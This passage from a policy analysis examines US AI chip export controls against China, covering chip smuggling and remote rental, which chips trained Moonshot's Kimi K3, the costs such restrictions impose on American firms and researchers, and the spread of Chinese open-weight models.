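The jump in the equipment share may also overstate the growth in Chinese suppliers' sales. Chinese chipmakers had been buying foreign machines early because they expected tighter rules, and in July 2024 the heads of two foreign equipment makers predicted that these purchases would soon fall. For example, if Chinese suppliers sell 10 machines a year and foreign sales fall from 90 to 40 when stockpiling ends, the Chinese share doubles from 10% to 20% without any increase in Chinese sales.

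Shivakumar and colleagues say that the 35% share beat the government's 30% target. But the 2015 roadmap set that target for equipment used to make 20–14 nm chips, and they think the recent gains probably came from equipment for older chips. China may therefore have missed the target that mattered for AI.

The threat of being cut off probably sped up the use of Chinese equipment, mainly for older chips. The case is weaker for advanced chips, because the controls also took away the machines, parts and advice that Chinese companies needed to make them. The chip controls have no comparison group as good as the 18 products of 2007. Even the strongest believers in substitution accept that controls give the leader some benefit. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar and colleagues write that the controls "briefly set back" China's efforts.

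### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also get round the restrictions. Chips are small and easy to hide, unlike the machines that make them, which are heavy and need expert installation. Singapore charged three men over $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. The men had allegedly deceived the manufacturers, Dell and Supermicro, and the servers went to Malaysia.

FDD treats smuggling as a sign that the controls work, because nobody would pay a large markup for something they could buy freely. The prices Chinese companies reportedly pay support this argument. According to Bloomberg's account of Chinese regulatory documents, summarised by The Standard, Moonshot AI signed contracts in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about four and a half times the American price. *Documents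 show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents.

A high price shows that chips are scarce, but not how many get past the restrictions. Even if a restriction made every chip very expensive, a rich company could still buy enough to train a frontier model.

Chips sold under license can also reach restricted buyers. The New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company cleared to build servers with H200s, and found it empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to an investment fund that the U.S. government had blacklisted. About two dozen firms had received approval by then, and the Times found that several of the others had ties to blacklisted companies or military contractors.

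Renting chips abroad was even easier. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service and fell outside the export rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the legal position of Chinese companies using foreign data centres before the new rule as "less settled".

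The November 2026 rule was an attempt to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, whereas DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips by early 2025. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used in commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

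The BIS rule on remote access to GPUs also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so by December it was too early to measure its effect on Chinese AI.

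### Which chips trained Kimi K3?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was one of the strongest Chinese models of the year. If Moonshot trained it on Chinese chips, that would be strong evidence that Chinese chips can replace American ones. If it used banned American chips, that would show that banned chips were getting past the export controls, but also that a leading Chinese developer still depended on Nvidia.

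Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes a post in which he added that the company had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He was more cautious than the headline, since he inferred the chips' purpose and did not tie them to K3. He claimed more firmly that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with his account (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

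A week later The Information, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell line to which the GB300 belongs. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, Moonshot combined the computers of at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither had enough Blackwells, and its engineers had to improve the connections between separate data centres. This could fit with what Kratsios said, since a Chinese cloud company may own a data centre in Thailand, but neither account came with public proof.

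Moonshot reportedly signed the contracts for the 32 B300 servers in August, after K3's release, so it cannot have trained K3 on those servers.

If The Information is right, the episode weakens FDD's 2025 claim that black markets could not provide the steady, large supply of matching chips needed to train a large model. Moonshot would have found enough, though with extra trouble and expense. Still, within 48 hours of K3's launch, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough chips to serve them. It relied heavily on Nvidia's H20s to run the model, even though Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips.

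Moonshot was also looking for more Blackwells to train a larger successor, K4. In the week Washington announced its rule on rented chips, the company abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. K4 will be better evidence about the controls than K3 if it arrives late or performs well on Chinese chips, provided outsiders can find out which chips Moonshot used.

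## What restrictions cost the leader

A restriction hurts sellers as well as buyers. When the US government stops Moonshot from buying Nvidia's best chips, Nvidia loses a customer and may have less to spend on research. Foreign customers may switch to suppliers that the US government doesn't control, and scientists may leave the country or stop working with colleagues abroad. Any of these could shrink the country's lead, even if the restriction also slows the follower.

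### Why lost sales might reduce research

Chip companies pay many of their costs before they sell anything. Suppose a company spends $10 billion designing a chip and expects to sell 10 million, so each sale has to recover $1,000 of the design cost. If a restriction takes away a fifth of those sales, each remaining one has to recover $1,250, and the company must charge more, accept lower profits or spend less on its next design. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) bases its case against the chip controls on these high fixed costs.

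*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), also written for ITIF, the foundation that employs Castro, estimates how much American companies would lose if they could sell no chips of any kind to China. China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, so they would lose about $77 billion in the first year. The American chip industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, the lost sales would cut research and development spending by about $14 billion, or 24%.

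Long acknowledges that this case is hypothetical, because the real controls cover only some chips and machines. In her mildest scenario, a blacklist costs American companies a tenth of their Chinese sales. They lose about $8 billion in sales and a little over $1 billion in research.

The model also assumes that foreign companies would make every sale the Americans lost. South Korean firms would gain the most, $21 billion, mainly from memory chips. The assumption is plausible for memory, since South Korea already makes a lot of it, but less plausible for the best AI chips, because no foreign company sells an equal to Nvidia's. The model doesn't account for American companies selling the same chips to other buyers.

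Long calls it conservative to assume that research spending stays a fixed share of revenue, since companies with falling revenue usually cut that share too. But a very profitable company could keep its research budget and pay its shareholders less.

### What happened to American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied companies that had lost Chinese customers because the Commerce Department put those customers on its export blacklists, mostly after 2014. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. They followed both groups from three years before the blacklisting to three years after.

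| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Profit before interest and tax | A fall equal to 25% of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Ended relationships with other Chinese customers | Up 50–75% |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60–68% |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. In the three years after the blacklisting, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

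Part of the damage came from suppliers doing more than the law required. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods to someone who was.

The $130 billion reflects investors' estimate of lost future profits, not losses the companies had already incurred, and it may include fear of further controls. Crosignani and colleagues left 17 cases out of their estimates of the effects on revenue and jobs because a customer's first blacklisting was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Excluding them could make the average effect look larger, but the researchers report similar, though less precise, results when they include those cases.

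The researchers' estimates do not cover research spending. Companies did not significantly reduce their spending on buildings and equipment, which the researchers take as a sign that long-term opportunities had not changed much. If so, the companies may have maintained their research spending as well.

### A study that found no harm to innovation

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares research spending at 30 leading chip companies from America and allied countries in the two years before and after each set of controls. It classifies companies as affected or unaffected based on what their managers told investors.

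After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the affected companies and the others both increased their research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies increased research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. CSIS found no company that told investors its innovation had declined because of the controls.

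The AI boom is the obvious explanation for the 68%. Washington restricted the chips and machines used to build advanced AI, so the affected companies were those whose products were suddenly in high demand. They might have spent even more without the controls. CSIS also mentions government subsidies, the companies' large market shares and their continued access to leading customers and suppliers outside China.

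The study could also understate the damage because of its sample. All 30 companies were in a leading share index in September 2024, two years after the controls, so the sample excluded any that had shrunk enough to drop out.

| | Crosignani and colleagues | Long | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | American suppliers in many industries | The American chip industry | 30 leading chip companies |
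| Event | Blacklisting of Chinese customers | Imagined loss of the whole Chinese market | Controls of 2019 and 2022 |
| Main outcome | Market value, revenue and jobs | Sales and research | Research and patents |
| Finding | Substantial losses | Research falls by 24% | No substantial evidence of harm |

These findings are compatible. The company accounts in Crosignani and colleagues' study end in 2022, so they show little about the chip controls of that October. A company can also lose sales in China and still spend more on research because its sales elsewhere are growing fast. There is good evidence that blacklisting hurts the firms that supply the blacklisted companies, but nobody has shown that it has reduced American research on AI chips.

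### Nvidia's missing Chinese sales

Nvidia's China business was already shrinking in 2025, but the company's overall growth hid the loss. Fortune (2025) reported that quarterly sales billed to China had fallen to $2.8 billion from $3.7 billion a year earlier. But billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips end up. Sales billed to Singapore were $10.1 billion in the same quarter, and Nvidia said the goods almost always went elsewhere.

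In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Licensed sales of Hopper chips, including the H200, to China brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2% of revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter with no data-centre computing sales to China.

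Beijing is partly responsible for the missing sales. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Huang had valued China's AI market at $50 billion. If the forecast holds, Nvidia's revenue for the financial year will be about $424 billion, so winning that entire market in one year would have added roughly 12%. Even without that revenue, Nvidia is not short of money for research. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research.

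Nvidia also had more orders than it could fill. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule on rented chips might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to other customers. If demand weakens, the same rule will start to reduce its sales, perhaps just as research becomes harder to fund.

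### Buyers who go elsewhere

Losing a sale does more lasting harm when a competitor makes it, because the competitor gets the money and the experience. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers of the blacklisted Chinese firms earned more revenue after the blacklisting, especially suppliers based in countries allied with the United States.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found a similar pattern in monthly trade data. After the United States unilaterally restricted exports of chip technology to China, American chip exports fell, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment.

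Some of that equipment came from American companies. The three largest American equipment makers have factories abroad, and two of them, KLA and Applied Materials, have committed to major expansions in Singapore. A CSIS study of the equipment industry found that these companies' sales to China were 1.1 times exports of such machines from the United States in 2016 and 3.1 times those exports in 2024. Some early controls applied only to goods shipped from the United States, so companies could avoid them by manufacturing elsewhere. The companies kept their Chinese revenue, but the United States lost some of the manufacturing jobs.

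A restriction can also disrupt a company's business with countries that the restriction does not target. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied American exporters after the US government restricted sales to Russia in 2014. The affected firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

### Satellites without American parts

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after launch. American engineers advised on the investigation, and a congressional committee later concluded that such help had improved China's rockets and missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which regulated them much like weapons from March 1999.

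The rules covered small components as well as whole satellites, and they applied to sales to allies. A European manufacturer that used one controlled American part needed US government permission to export the satellite and could not launch it from China. The French company Alcatel therefore designed satellites without such parts, and these satellites became known as "ITAR-free". A Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

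American industry groups often said that the country's share of the satellite export market had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. By one estimate, Alcatel's share of the market doubled between 1998 and 2004, to more than 20%. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies blamed the export rules for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

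The fall from 73% to 25% overstates the rule's effect. The 73% figure dates from four years before the rule took effect, and other measures of market share fell less. Manufacturers competed for only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of orders could change the shares considerably. Demand also collapsed after the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001. European manufacturers had merged, with government support, into larger companies, and a weak euro made their products cheaper for a time. The survey relied on companies that wanted the rules changed.

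Alcatel's redesign is better evidence, because without the rules the company would have had little commercial reason to avoid American parts. It shows that the rules drove some customers away, but not how many.

The "ITAR-free" line ended in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly classified some components. That January, a new law had allowed the president to loosen the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control, though the ban on exporting them to China stayed. American companies now build most of the world's satellites, but mainly because SpaceX makes thousands for its own Starlink network, so this is weak evidence that the reform won back foreign customers.

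### Encryption for export

In the early 1990s the United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon. Software companies could easily export only weakened versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer network to try them all. In August 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message this way, which had been protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Americans could use a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break by guessing.

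Other countries could make substitutes without American factories because the mathematics was public. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, and 167 of them used strong encryption. Some foreign companies sold strong encryption add-ons for American browsers. RSA, a leading American encryption firm, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 where staff could develop strong encryption products outside the reach of the American rules.

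No reliable figures show how much of the encryption market American firms lost, and a count of products doesn't measure market share. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated the lost sales at a few hundred million dollars a year at least. Yet Netscape and Microsoft continued to dominate the browser market. Customers could buy American software and add foreign encryption, so they had less reason to abandon the American product.

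The government moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, and from January 2000 it let companies export products of almost any strength after a technical review. It acted under pressure from industry, privacy campaigners, the courts and foreign competition. The reform came before any foreign company had overtaken the American leaders, so nobody knows whether one would have.

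The weakened versions also made Americans less secure. Much software still supported the old export keys long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using these keys, and then read messages that users thought were safe.

### Researchers who leave or never come

A leader can also lose people. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. The National Institutes of Health, which fund much American medical research, separately investigated scientists they suspected of hiding foreign support. Scientists might avoid even ordinary collaboration to stay out of trouble, though neither programme banned it.

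In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the publications of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the measure included the impact of their papers. The decline was greatest in fields that had collaborated most with China.

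The comparison controls for anything that affected all international research equally, but it cannot fully control for the pandemic, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. The study also covers the life sciences, and AI researchers may find it easier to collaborate remotely because they don't need biological samples.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines the wider effects of tension between the United States and China. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many chose another English-speaking country instead. If both figures are proportional falls, about 19% fewer of these students would come and then stay. The paper also estimates that hostility towards Chinese people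 reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

China's scientists suffered as well. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found that average publication quality fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The decline was larger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. These studies show that science lost on both sides, but not which country lost more, so a country that wanted only to stay ahead could regard the result as a success.

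Established AI researchers have mostly stayed in America. In the study Qian cites, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers stayed from 2019 to 2025, a loss of only about 2% a year. Qian adds that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so America would lose a great deal if they left.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. Someone with a job at a leading laboratory has strong reasons to stay, while a 22-year-old in Beijing can choose a university in London or Toronto and so won't appear in a study of people who were already in America. A fall in student numbers takes years to affect the number of senior researchers, so it would do little to the American lead during a pause of a year or two but could matter in a contest that lasts decades.

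Chip controls may help America keep its researchers. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and that their shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. If the controls cause part of that shortage, they make American laboratories more attractive.

### When a restriction costs the leader least

Restrictions on satellites and encryption show how costly such measures can be when buyers can buy elsewhere. The chip controls differ in three ways that affect the cost.

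| Restriction | Substitutes abroad | Allies | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites after 1999 | Europe made comparable ones | Did not follow the American rules | Whole satellites and small parts, even for allies |
| Encryption in the 1990s | Anyone with the skill could write it | Some allowed stronger exports | Ordinary commercial software |
| Chipmaking machines since 2022 | Japan and the Netherlands made some of the best | Both later joined in part | Advanced machines, while sales of many older ones continued |
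| AI chips since 2022 | China's were weaker and scarcer | American rules also covered chips made in Taiwan | The most capable chips, with changing limits |

Substitutes matter most when a restriction begins, because customers have little choice if a substitute is years away. A leader can also overestimate how far ahead it is. The American think tank CNAS (2020) warned that controls could do lasting damage to American firms if they ignored how widely technical knowledge had spread.

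Allies can remove some of the substitutes by restricting their own exports. Before the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's machines, Chinese buyers facing American controls bought more of them. In a debate with Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman accept that controls reduce American profits, but they think the relative position of American and foreign firms matters more. They think the real danger is that foreign competitors undercut the controls, help China catch up and leave American firms competing with Chinese products around the world.

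Export control agreements with allies can also increase trade among their members. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) studied trade between 1965 and 2010 and found that countries in the same agreements traded considerably more with each other than with non-members. The increase was about as large as from a preferential trade deal. Such agreements still depend on companies in each member country following the rules. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners ran a joint system to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg nevertheless sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery.

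A narrow rule lets companies keep more customers, provided they can tell whom it covers. American suppliers could not be sure where their goods would end up, so they dropped Chinese customers who were not blacklisted. Scientists had a similar reason to avoid all ties to China if they were unsure which ones might bring an investigation.

Narrow rules can also be too easy to avoid. CSIS's study of the equipment industry argues that half measures have nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits. According to the study, China has already decided to replace American technology, so milder rules will not persuade it to stop. This is an argument against loopholes more than against narrow rules. A government could restrict only a few advanced machines but apply the rule wherever they were made. American companies could then keep selling older machines to China, but would gain nothing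 by moving production of the advanced ones to Singapore.

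## When the leader closes its models and the follower opens them

A foreign company that cannot buy an American chip usually has to settle for a worse one, but a company that cannot get an American AI model, or finds it too expensive, can often download a Chinese one for free. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while most Chinese companies have published the weights of theirs. The United States could therefore continue to make the best models and still lose influence over the technology that other countries use. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's frontier-model strategy may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

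### How a free model could win influence

The argument has four steps. First, companies adopt an open model because it is free to download and cheap to run. Second, developers adapt it to their needs and share the results. Third, other firms write tools for it and make their chips work with it, which makes it easier for more companies to adopt. Finally, so many people rely on the model that its supplier, or the supplier's government, can raise prices, shape technical standards or threaten to withhold the next version.

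A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), published that November, treats the last step as Beijing's aim. It quotes China's State Council calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy describing "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These phrases are fair evidence of what Chinese officials want. Whether they get it depends on how many people use the models and how hard it is for those users to switch to others.

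### What the figures count

Supporters and critics of Chinese models cite similar numbers, mostly from two American services, Hugging Face and OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose and measures use in tokens of text.

| Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models had 41% of downloads over a year | Downloads from Hugging Face, among models with an identifiable country | Whether anyone used the model afterwards |
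| Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads by January 2026 | All Hugging Face downloads of the Qwen family | How many separate users there were |
| Qwen has more than 151,000 derivatives | Modified versions on Hugging Face | Private versions, and whether anyone uses the public ones |
| Chinese open models reached 30% of use in some weeks of 2025 | Peak weeks in a study with OpenRouter | The rest of the year |
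| 60% of American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, in August 2026 | Tokens sent through OpenRouter | Models that companies run themselves or buy directly |

The 41% figure and the count of derivatives come from an opinion piece in allAfrica that favours China's position. The 700 million and 30% figures come from a16z, an American venture capital firm that wants more support for American open models. Uren (2026) takes the August figure from the House report.

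Downloads are the weakest of these measures. A student who tries a model once and a bank that uses it for a million customers may each count as one download. Derivatives show that developers modified a model, but the changes can be slight.

The OpenRouter data measure actual use. If most of the 60% went to Chinese models, their share of American requests was above 30%. This fits an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky, which *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites, that Chinese open models have more than a third of business use through OpenRouter. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run a model on their own computers. But there is also a bias in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. People who use a service like OpenRouter are often comparing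 prices, whereas a company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy it from the developer.

A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If American and Chinese models each handled half the tokens at that price difference, the Chinese models would account for about 3% of spending. Even that money may go to American companies that host the models.

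### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The committees examined three American companies in detail. They call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases show why a company might choose a Chinese model but not how many do.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

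These companies had practical reasons for their choices. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few closed suppliers. In their November report, they concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want.

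But the Airbnb case shows little sign of Chinese influence so far. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb's models run on a US-based provider's computers, so Alibaba cannot simply switch them off.

The chairmen argue that a model also carries its developers' priorities and assumptions into every product built on it, and that ordinary tests may not detect the resulting security problems. Uren finds this part of the report vague, because any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. He is reassured that DoorDash treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files.

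### How hard it is to leave

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think the problem will be worse with AI models, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

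This makes Chinese models harder to find than a radio on a mast, but probably quicker to replace. The chairmen say that replacing models can take months, while removing foreign technology like Huawei's takes years. Cursor has told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This suggests that customers can switch, though Cursor has not yet done so and is better placed than most because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

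A model that a customer has already downloaded keeps working if the supplier cuts the customer off. The customer still depends on the supplier for new versions, but several Chinese companies publish competing models, so a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can try another. The danger is greater if Beijing restricts all these companies at once and no other country has an open model that is nearly as good.

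The committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also report that developers have kept prices low despite heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. Customers who chose Chinese models for their low prices may therefore face higher prices later. They can then compare the new price with the cost of switching, as they would with any software.

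There is less evidence that free models draw customers to other Chinese technology. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, it also released tools for running the model efficiently. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Huawei quickly made K3 work on systems built with their own chips. Companies could then run K3 on those chips, but this does not show that anyone abroad bought the chips to do so. K3 also runs on Nvidia's chips, so a free Chinese model can create business for an American company.

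Chinese models can spread through local firms too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that the Indian company Sarvam was starting to sell them. Sarvam's customers may come to rely more on Sarvam than on China, since a reseller can change the model behind its service.

### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026, days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, a group of American companies published an open letter defending open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention China by name. The signatories argue that American leadership will depend less on any single frontier model than on how widely AI spreads through the economy, and that open weights would help by giving businesses cheap models for ordinary tasks and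 keeping them from being locked into one supplier. They accept that open weights carry real risks, but think relying only on closed models is risky too, because a few companies would then control systems whose failures outsiders may not be able to detect.

According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, 25 companies initially signed the letter, and OpenAI and Google joined the next day. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. Many of them had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and DoorDash uses Chinese models. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

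Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not sign the letter. It published its own statement three days later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's claim that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei warned instead that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's, and that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

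Both Anthropic and the signatories opposed a ban on open weights as such. They differed more over distillation. The letter calls it a widely used technique and asks policymakers not to confuse it with theft, though it accepts that they should act against unlawful extraction from closed models. The White House had just accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build K3, which Moonshot denied. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply that "open source is not open season on American IP". Anthropic says Chinese companies have copied its models on a huge scale, so it has more reason than most to want strict rules.

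### Banning Chinese models or funding American ones

Most of the proposed bans are narrow. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The committees would extend this to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work. They would also remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer guests under these proposals.

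Administration officials had discussed a milder measure for private companies, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Companies would have to disclose their use of Chinese models, which might discourage it without angering industry or Beijing as much as new restrictions would. MacCarthy mentions stronger options, including an order under emergency economic powers.

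A general ban would be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can limit the risks of published weights only at certain chokepoints. MacCarthy proposes requiring cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign model has passed American safety tests before hosting it. A company that already had a copy of the model could still run it privately.

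A ban would also do little about influence abroad, since businesses in India or Kenya would keep using the same models while American companies faced higher costs. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open models in general would hand leadership in them to other countries.

The alternative is to build better American open models. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published some, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. The committees propose a national initiative that would give developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, and would make the federal government a customer. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a term that usually means legal protection for those who meet set conditions.

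The committees also want American developers to have "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren jokes that this would horrify lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic, since it might amount to a legal framework for distillation. The companies could also fairly object that if an American developer distilled a frontier model and published the weights, Chinese developers could download the result. The United States would gain influence over what other countries use, but its lead in capability might shrink. A government therefore needs to decide which matters more before it funds such models.

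### Losing access overnight

In June 2026, foreign users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. MacCarthy wrote in July that US authorities had begun to use export controls as a licensing system, deciding which American models the public could use and which were limited to approved users. He said they did this partly because they suspected that Chinese organisations could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure.

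This power may offer protection, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to distrust American suppliers. MacCarthy calls it an "effective kill switch" and expects it to be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". Alcatel reasoned the same way when it designed satellites without American parts. A closed American model may be better, but a foreign bank doesn't have to worry about losing a model that it runs on its own computers.

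But MacCarthy names no customer that left an American supplier, so his claim is a prediction. OpenRouter's August figure covers only requests from America, so it cannot show how foreigners reacted. Even a rise in foreign use of Chinese models after June would be hard to interpret, because Kimi K3 came out in July and some customers would have tried it anyway. Better evidence would be companies that changed suppliers and cited the suspension, or a larger shift in countries that lost access than in those that kept it.

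MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities had also told users in China to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. Until then, the authorities had tolerated the foreign proxies that many Chinese researchers used to reach American models.

### China's limits near the frontier

As Chinese models improved, Beijing began to consider closing some of them. The House committees cite a September report in which an American frontier developer said Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

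In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also limit the overseas use of language models that officials considered "world-leading." The next month, Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

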